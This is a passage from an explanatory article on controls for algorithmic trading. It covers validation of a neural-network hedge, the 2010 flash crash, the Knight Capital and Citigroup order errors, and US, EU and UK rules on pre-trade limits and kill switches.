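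The new guidance is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to the letter, sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A network that only calculates hedges appears to be covered. The term "agentic" may cause confusion, because researchers call any program trained by reinforcement learning an "agent", even if it involves no language model.

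The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles in 2023 as Supervisory Statement 1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles call for independent validation and for procedures to deal with models that perform badly.

### Overseeing a learned hedge

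In independent validation, people who didn't build the network look for its faults. They should check the objective, because one that ignores gains or rewards market returns may not produce the hedge the bank wants. They should also compare the network with the best simple rule for the job, such as a no-trade band when trading is costly. The test data should come from years that weren't used to train the network or fit the simulator.

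Validators can sometimes approximate the network with a readable formula. Zernikov searched for short formulas that reproduce the network's correction to delta from three inputs: the option's strike relative to the index, its remaining life and expected volatility. The formulas kept much of the network's advantage, but also its weakness in difficult years. A readable formula makes it easier to examine in advance what happens when volatility fails to rise in a falling market. However, validators need to test the formula's trades as well as its fit. Zernikov also tested a smoothed version that changed the hedge by only 0.006 units on average, yet its scores were significantly different in some years.

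Stress tests should include paths that the simulator would rarely or never produce. One should resemble 2022, with a long fall in the index and little increase in expected volatility. Another should contain a sudden 20% drop with no chance to trade, as in 1987. The bank should also simulate its own market impact. Buehler and colleagues explain how to let the network's trades move the simulated price, but their experiments don't include this. The effect of other banks with similar hedges is even harder to model. Banks that train on the same price history may end up with policies that trade in the same direction at the same time.

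Once the network is in use, the bank can calculate a simple hedge every day without trading it and compare its results with the network's. Real differences take time to show up in profits, as the few independent periods in these tests suggest, but the bank can see the gap between the two positions immediately. In Zernikov's tests, the average gap never exceeded 0.052 units per option in any year, so a gap of 0.2 would be worth investigating.

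A limit on that gap would also cap the damage. In the earlier example with calls on 100,000 shares, the bank might let the network's hedge differ from delta by at most 5,000 shares. If the price moved by $10 before anyone reacted, its hedge could lose at most $50,000 more than the delta hedge. This is a better safeguard than a limit on the position alone, because a hedge can be too small as well as too large. However, it would sometimes stop the network from making a useful correction.

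The bank also needs a fallback, because a kill switch would leave the options unhedged. It can use the simple hedge it already calculates, but which rule is best depends on the market. In the tests by Colombi and colleagues, plain delta's results in 2020 varied three times as much as the network's and about twice as much as the delta-vega rule's. In 2022 plain delta's results varied least of the three. Switching also requires trades, possibly large ones in a market already under stress, so the bank should decide beforehand who can order the switch and how quickly to make it.

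## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike a hedging policy, an execution algorithm only carries out an order that someone else has chosen. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, one such program sold 75,000 stock index futures in about twenty minutes. It followed a fixed rule and used no AI. While it was running, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in less than five minutes and then regained most of the loss.

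### Selling a fixed share of the volume

One common type of execution algorithm targets a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume. With a target of 9%, the program sells 900 contracts in the next minute if 10,000 were traded in the last. It sells faster when the market is busier, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more. Users can also set a minimum price, a minimum duration or a maximum number of contracts per minute.

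On 6 May, the seller placed an order to sell about $4.1 billion of E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 worth $50 per index point. It wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. It set no limit on price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas.

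*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that traders had exchanged about 5,900 E-minis a minute over the previous three days. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to finish. It started at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, so it would still have been selling when the stock market closed at 4 p.m. Instead, it finished in about twenty minutes because volume was many times higher.

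According to the staff report, the order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. That makes it hard to accept Nautilus's description of the order as "large but basically unremarkable". The same company had made a sale of this size before, using manual trading and several algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

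### How volume feeds on itself

The algorithm's own sales count as volume, but this effect is small. The larger one comes from what happens to a contract after the sale. A short-term trader who buys it may sell it seconds later to another short-term trader, who sells it again. Each resale adds to the volume that the algorithm measures. In simplified form,

sales this minute = 0.09 × volume last minute

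volume this minute = B + m × sales this minute

B is the trading that would have happened anyway, and m is the number of times each contract changes hands within the minute, counting the original sale. The table assumes that B is 10,000 contracts.

| Minute | Sales if m = 1 | Volume if m = 1 | Sales if m = 10 | Volume if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
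| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

If nobody resells, the algorithm settles at 989 contracts a minute. With m at 10, it is selling almost four times as much by the fifth minute and still accelerating, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. Volume levels off at B/(1 − 0.09m) if m is below about 11. Above that, it grows until something else stops it. Nobody has published a value of m for that afternoon, and frightened investors were also adding to volume. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes the same feedback, in which surging volume sped up selling that was set at 9% of volume.

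The feedback in the flash crash came from changes in trading volume, which the rule used as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. The volatility funds of 2018 had a similar problem, except that their feedback came from changes in price.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Prices had been falling all day over bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were already scarce when the order started. The times below come from the staff report.

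| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm begins to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | E-minis fall about 3%, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings, while the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
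| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 3:08 | E-minis are almost back to where they were before the drop |

In the fourteen seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and their combined position barely changed. Under the 9% rule, that volume still allowed the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

The pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Some investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, and one sale can trigger the next. If the exchange's software calculated that a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it halted trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then set the new price.

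Individual shares were disrupted more severely than futures, and for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent trades were possible because market makers had left stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at prices so far from the market that nobody expected them to be filled.

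### Why the fastest traders stopped absorbing sales

High-frequency traders usually buy from someone who wants to sell now, sell to the next buyer and keep a small difference, often a single tick of $12.50 per E-mini contract. The strategy depends on holding very little inventory. A firm holding 4,000 E-minis when the index falls 55 points, or about 5%, loses $11 million. To limit such losses, firms set a ceiling on their inventory and sell as they approach it.

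This is sensible for the firm, but it means high-frequency traders can bridge only a short gap between sellers and longer-term buyers. The algorithm had 75,000 contracts to sell. During the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the high-frequency traders in their sample together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

Many firms also had automatic pauses that stopped their programs after an unusually large price move so that staff could check the data and their positions. The staff report describes firms widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, trading less or leaving the market. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed buyers when prices were falling fastest. A safeguard like the kill switch can therefore make a market more dangerous if many firms use it at once.

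### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each buyer and seller. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers sorted them by behaviour, because traders in this market have no official roles.

To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day could typically differ from that position by no more than 0.5% of volume. The 16 most active intermediaries counted as high-frequency traders, and the rest as market makers. Investors who ended a day with net purchases or sales of at least 15% of their volume counted as fundamental buyers or sellers.

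The researchers then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second. For high-frequency traders, the relation was statistically the same during the fall as over the previous three days, but it changed for market makers. High-frequency traders' share of volume fell from 34% before the crash to 29% on 6 May, but they traded more contracts than usual that day because total volume had more than doubled.

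Unlike patient dealers, however, high-frequency traders usually took up waiting offers just before the price rose. Over the three normal days, they made 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting offer, but 58% of those just before a price rise and 15% of those just after. They bought the last contracts at the old price and often offered contracts at the new one. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this as consistent with sniping, in which the fastest traders take up offers that slower traders haven't yet updated.

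The study's conclusion became milder over the years. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version reports only that the traders' trading pattern did not change.

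These statements are compatible. Traders can amplify a fall without changing their behaviour, because selling 2,000 contracts is routine when there are plenty of buyers but harmful when there are almost none. The data also cover only completed trades, so they can't show whether a firm withdrew from the market by cancelling its waiting orders. High-frequency traders probably did not start the fall but did deepen it, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

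The study isn't independent confirmation of the staff report either. All of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report drew on an early version of their analysis.

### Objections to the official account

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected the day after the report appeared. It said that the seller accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of the order went through while prices were rising. It added that other traders couldn't see the size of the full order. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit those in the staff report, which found that the seller sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts while prices were falling.

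The 5% figure is a weak reason to discount the order, because most sales that afternoon came from traders who had just bought and would soon buy again. It is better to compare the order with the trades of fundamental buyers and sellers, who wanted to change their positions for longer. Between 2:32 and the pause, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, close to the algorithm's 35,000. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the order, the two groups would have been almost in balance. The percentage may also be low because the algorithm's target was 9% of the previous minute's volume. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, that is only 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

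CME Group's point about the rally is stronger. The algorithm sold about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall and roughly twice as many afterwards, yet prices rose because buyers had returned. Its selling alone therefore can't explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula also predicts a much smaller fall than occurred.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, suggest why buyers were missing. Index arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis when they are cheaper than SPY, an ETF that tracks the same index, and sell SPY, so a seller of futures can reach buyers in the stock market. The paper presents suggestive evidence that this link broke shortly before the crash, leaving the seller with only the buyers in Chicago. At the widest gap, E-minis were offered at over 1% less than the bid for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the seller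 lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at such prices, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value, and writes that the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

Others doubted that the seller pushed prices down. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's orders only waited for buyers and never took up existing bids. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's own trading data, found that half of the orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

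In 2015 US prosecutors and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't establish how the orders affected prices on 6 May.

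Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation with a record of all E-mini orders at the ten best prices on each side of the market, timed to the millisecond. Sell orders built up in the hour before the crash, but only well away from the current price. On a range of other days, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the current price had almost no relation to later price moves. They conclude that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the staff account fits the data. They can't rule out that some programs reacted to distant orders, because nobody outside the firms has seen the programs. For the same reason, it is unclear whether any of the high-frequency traders used trained models.

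They also found that, as the crash began, reports of some SPY trades arrived later and later, so traders who relied on that feed saw old prices. The official account leaves this out. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. The exchange's five-second pause happened at nearly the same time. The evidence that the pause worked therefore rests largely on its timing, and the corrected labels may also have contributed to the recovery.

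I put most weight on the combination of a large sell order that ignored price and a thin market. Neither is enough on its own. A market with thousands of waiting buyers could have absorbed the order, as it did after 2:46, and the algorithm would have sold far less in those minutes with a cap on its rate. At a maximum of 1,000 contracts a minute, the order would have taken at least 75 minutes and could still have finished before the close. Such a cap would, however, leave the fund company exposed for longer if the market kept falling.

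### Price bands and pauses

CME Group said its order size limits, credit checks and price checks worked as designed that day. The algorithm didn't trigger them because it sent many small orders at market prices. Regulators therefore concentrated on the market as a whole. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro testified that the agency was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes, as CME Group had urged.

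This kind of halt starts only after someone has traded at a bad price. In 2013 exchanges began to replace it with price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which prevent the bad trade. For the most heavily traded shares, the band usually extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $39.98 can't trade below $37.98, let alone at one cent. If the best orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

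Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. According to a CFA Institute summary of a 2012 study by Madhavan, such reforms should help, but another flash crash remains possible. The study linked the extreme price moves to the splitting of trading across many venues.

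The bands faced their first hard test on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but some funds fell by more than a third while the shares they held lost far less.

The pauses were part of the reason. Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late and others were paused, so dealers could not reliably calculate that value or count on being able to hedge. The price bands also limited rises, so a fund that had opened far too low could hit its upper limit as it recovered and be paused again. Rules written for individual securities had interrupted the trading that links their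 prices, much as the broken link between E-minis and SPY had in 2010.

Exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. The main exchange now extends its reopening auction and widens the range of permitted prices until buy and sell orders match. Other venues wait for that auction to finish.

Market-wide halts have had mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell past 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first pause, probably because investors hurried to sell before the market shut. The regulator abandoned the rule that night. The US thresholds are further apart, and they did better in March 2020, when the 7% rule stopped trading four times during the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended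 and found no significant rush to sell as prices neared the threshold. The halts gave buyers time to arrive, but prices still fell further after some of them, as one would expect when the news is bad.

The bands also depend on software that can fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them wrongly halted trading in dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

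## Missing and weak order limits: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Price bands and trading pauses work at the exchange, after a firm has sent its orders. The firm's own pre-trade controls are supposed to stop faulty orders before they leave the firm. At Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, these controls let through billions of dollars of unintended orders. Both firms' software followed programmed rules, not trained models. Knight had no effective limit on its total position, while Citigroup's limits were too high or too easy to dismiss.

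### Knight Capital's order router

Knight was a US broker and market maker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a fault in one of Knight's programs cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received parent orders from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until each parent order was filled. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send child orders for 300, 300 and 400 shares and then stop. To stop at the right moment, it needed a running count of the shares already traded.

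Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the running count to an earlier step in the router's program and didn't retest Power Peg. If reactivated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote router code for it that was meant to replace the old Power Peg code. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

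The first signs of trouble were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff between 8:01 a.m. and the market open. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the opening at 9:30, flagged orders reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began to send child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router. While staff tried to find the fault, the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so flagged orders started Power Peg there too.

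In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors therefore traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others.

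Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router. One limited prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that customers sent before the market opened, including these 212. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order went into a holding account, the "33 Account", which had a $2 million position limit that wasn't connected to the router.

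The limit therefore depended on someone noticing a breach. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held positions from several sources.

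Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. For the failures in 2012, the SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

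On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade in futures on a world share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order form let the trader enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of index units in it. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order became a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

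Another field normally showed the value of the basket. That morning its price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader who expected to sell $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings came from hard blocks and soft alerts. Hard blocks cancelled any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Single-stock orders above $50 million or above 30% of the stock's average daily volume triggered soft alerts, as did baskets above $100 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 warnings came from hard blocks.

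The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The alert for the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it did not show the basket's value because the market data was missing, so one broken feed had weakened two checks. A final window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders went to an execution algorithm that used past trading volume to schedule its sales over the day, so a surge in trading would not have sped up the selling as it did in the 2010 flash crash. Because the sales were spread over the whole day, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader stopped it.

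| What happened to the basket | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders after selling has begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders continue without suspension | 42 | $24.6 billion |
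| Citigroup actually sells | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

A control on how fast orders went out caused most of the suspensions. A control on price moves suspended only eight orders. It stopped the selling of a stock once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next 26 months.

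Two teams should have noticed the orders. The first was a desk that usually looked after external clients but was covering for the team that normally watched the algorithm, whose staff were on leave. The desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. As share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

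By then the trader had found the mistake. At 9:07, while checking whether a colleague had recorded the client's trade, the trader saw a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of $1.075 billion. Cancelling the basket took several attempts, the last of which succeeded at 9:10:30.

An index of large European companies outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early.

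### What a hard cap would have changed

No one at Knight had asked for the extra trades, whereas at Citigroup a person entered the order and then confirmed it twice. The Citigroup case is evidence against relying on approval alone, although the approver's job was made harder by a window that hid 693 of its 711 warnings.

The table estimates what three kinds of hard limit would have done, assuming that each firm's position grew steadily and that losses were proportional to the position. Knight's long and short positions together grew by about $2.5 million a second, and it lost about 7% of their final value. Citigroup sold about $1.7 million a second and lost about 3.4%.

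| Hard limit | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million on each order | No effect, since the average trade was about 100 shares | Up to $73 billion could still have gone through |
| Total size of the parent order or basket | Stops each parent order once it is full | A $4 billion cap cancels the whole basket |
| $100 million on total exposure from these orders | Stops after about 40 seconds with a loss of about $7 million | Stops after about a minute with a loss of about $3 million |
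| $500 million on total exposure from these orders | Stops after about 3½ minutes with a loss of about $35 million | Stops after about 5 minutes with a loss of about $17 million |

Actual losses would probably have been lower, because small positions move prices less than large ones. Knight's position may also have grown slowly at first, then faster after staff removed the new code from the other servers. If so, a cap would have taken longer to trigger.

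At Knight, the best check would have been to compare the shares that went into the router with the shares it traded. If the 212 parent orders had averaged 1,000 shares, the correct total would have been 212,000 shares, but Knight traded 397 million. The SEC lists a comparison of orders entering and leaving the router among the controls Knight lacked. A similar check, counting harvested accounts, would have exposed Betterment's coding errors.

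If Knight's existing $2 million limit had been connected to the router, it would have stopped the router within about a second at this pace. A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher, because Knight traded large amounts for customers and for itself, but a limit on unmatched trades can be low because a system that works properly should produce few of them.

At Citigroup, the $2 billion hard block applied to each stock separately. The typing error multiplied every order by roughly 7,700, so the block mainly caught sell orders that the trader had meant to be larger than about $260,000. The average intended order was $166,000. Citigroup had not installed a hard block on the value of a whole basket in London, although its equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times that size.

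A $4 billion cap does not catch smaller errors, such as a $580 million basket that is ten times the intended size. Such an error would do less harm, because the algorithm spreads its sales over the day. Even a $3.9 billion basket would have been sold at an average of about $9 million a minute, compared with the $100 million a minute that Citigroup actually sold. Soft alerts are needed to catch smaller errors, and they have to be rare and clear enough for traders to read.

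Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London, cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. It also added a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume, which the FCA says would have stopped every order in the basket. These controls work the same way whatever produces the order, as FMSB argues for AI, but they protect a firm only if they cover the total across orders as well as each order.

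### The US Market Access Rule

Knight had been legally required to have such controls for about a year. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar platform, including those that let customers use their connection.

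A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that look like duplicates and orders that breach set limits on price or size, either individually or together within a short time. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's settlement resolved the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

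Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether the monitoring screen could stop an order. The written description of the controls left out important trading desks for months. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, but he did not certify that its controls complied.

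The SEC treated that wording as an unintentional drafting error, and correcting it would not have stopped any trades. A better assessment would have started from possible failures, such as a router that never stops sending orders, and then looked for the control that would catch each one.

### RTS 6 in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets more detailed requirements for firms that use algorithmic trading under MiFID II, covering the whole life of an algorithm. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

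A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. This includes checking that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems and behaves acceptably in stressed markets. The firm must also show that its trading systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

For each instrument it trades by algorithm, the firm needs limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages to the exchange. It also needs a throttle that stops a strategy after a set number of repeated runs. At Knight, a well-set throttle could have stopped the loop even if nobody had understood its cause.

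While the algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The firm must have a kill switch that works immediately on every exchange it uses. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. Knight had no guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. At Citigroup, about three and a half minutes passed between the trader's first look at the position and the cancellation. At the average pace, that was enough time to sell another $350 million.

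Each year, the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and compliance, and write a validation report. Its risk function leads the work and senior management approves the report.

Citigroup had nearly all the types of control that these rules describe. UK regulators fined the firm for how it had set and monitored those controls, and for the gaps in them. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly since 2018, and internal auditors had reported in 2020 that managers did not monitor how often traders overrode soft alerts. The authority's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority.

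An earlier incident at Citigroup resembled Knight's. In January 2021, staff switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off three other controls at the same time, including the one that detects duplicate orders. That May, an algorithm working on a single client order began sending about 600 orders a second, and it had produced more than a million by the time staff cancelled it. Citigroup's monitoring teams saw nothing because the disabled controls sent no alerts, and the exchange was the first to notice the problem.

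An outside reviewer appointed after the 2022 incident found that Citigroup tested each of its systems separately but did not test the path of an order through all of them. Staff could test the whole path by entering an obviously wrong basket in a test environment and seeing where it is stopped. They could then repeat the test with a price feed missing, the condition under which Citigroup's checks failed together.

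### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

The 2022 crash hit Nordic shares especially hard, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) followed it up in 2024 with a joint review by national supervisors. The supervisors found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what supervisors should expect from firms.

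The briefing requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft alerts. A block that a trader or the trading desk can override does not count as hard, and traders must not get around one by splitting an order. Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. If one trader sets off many soft alerts, monitoring staff should receive a warning. To dismiss a soft alert, a trader should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order. At Citigroup, the trader dismissed hundreds of alerts with one click, and having to retype the size of the basket might well have exposed the mistake.

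Limits on value and volume should apply to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total of child orders. ESMA's reason for checking the total is to prevent loops, and Knight lacked this check.

ESMA lets firms set the level of each limit but expects them to justify the levels with data, record how often each limit triggers and review them regularly. This flexibility is sensible, since the right limit for a large index fund would be useless for a small company's shares. But it also means that a block as high as Citigroup's $2 billion could still formally count as "hard". To see that such a block offers little protection, supervisors would have to compare it with the desk's normal orders.

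Under the briefing, a firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The firm must help set the limits and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A broker that lets clients trade through its connection must apply its own controls to their orders, even if the clients have controls too.

ESMA defines a material change as anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples for retesting include new markets, new data feeds, different alert thresholds or kill-switch logic, and retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. To follow this advice, a firm whose model retrains every night would probably need automatic tests each morning and a rule that keeps the previous version in use if the new one fails.

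The briefing mostly applies existing rules to AI. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list is open to annual review. Transparency duties can apply if a system interacts directly with people. ESMA wants firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessment and to be able to explain how it affects an algorithm's decisions. Some firms now feed signals from neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI into conventional trading programs, often without human intervention. ESMA asks these firms to consider the full range of such signals when they set limits.

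That last request is useful because a trained model may produce larger orders than any seen in testing, whereas a programmer can often work out the range of a fixed rule's orders from the code. The firm should therefore base the hard limit on the loss it can bear, not on the model's past behaviour.

### What the UK review found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read their latest self-assessments and validation reports, asked for further data and met some of the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most understood their duties under RTS 6. Many firms ran the checks on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. Several tested new algorithms with small real trades before allowing larger ones.

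The weaknesses were mainly in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for a limit, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Testing at some firms covered too few market conditions. Firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some knew too little about how the suppliers had developed them. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing.

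After the review, the FCA required two of the firms to give formal assurances of progress, according to its 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only ten firms whose main business is algorithmic trading. Such firms may have better controls than a large bank, where dozens of desks use different systems. The FCA also started from documents that the firms had written about themselves, and Knight's own assessment in 2011 had been favourable. The additional data and meetings make the review stronger than a survey, but the FCA does not report testing the firms' systems with faulty orders.

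### When a tight limit causes harm

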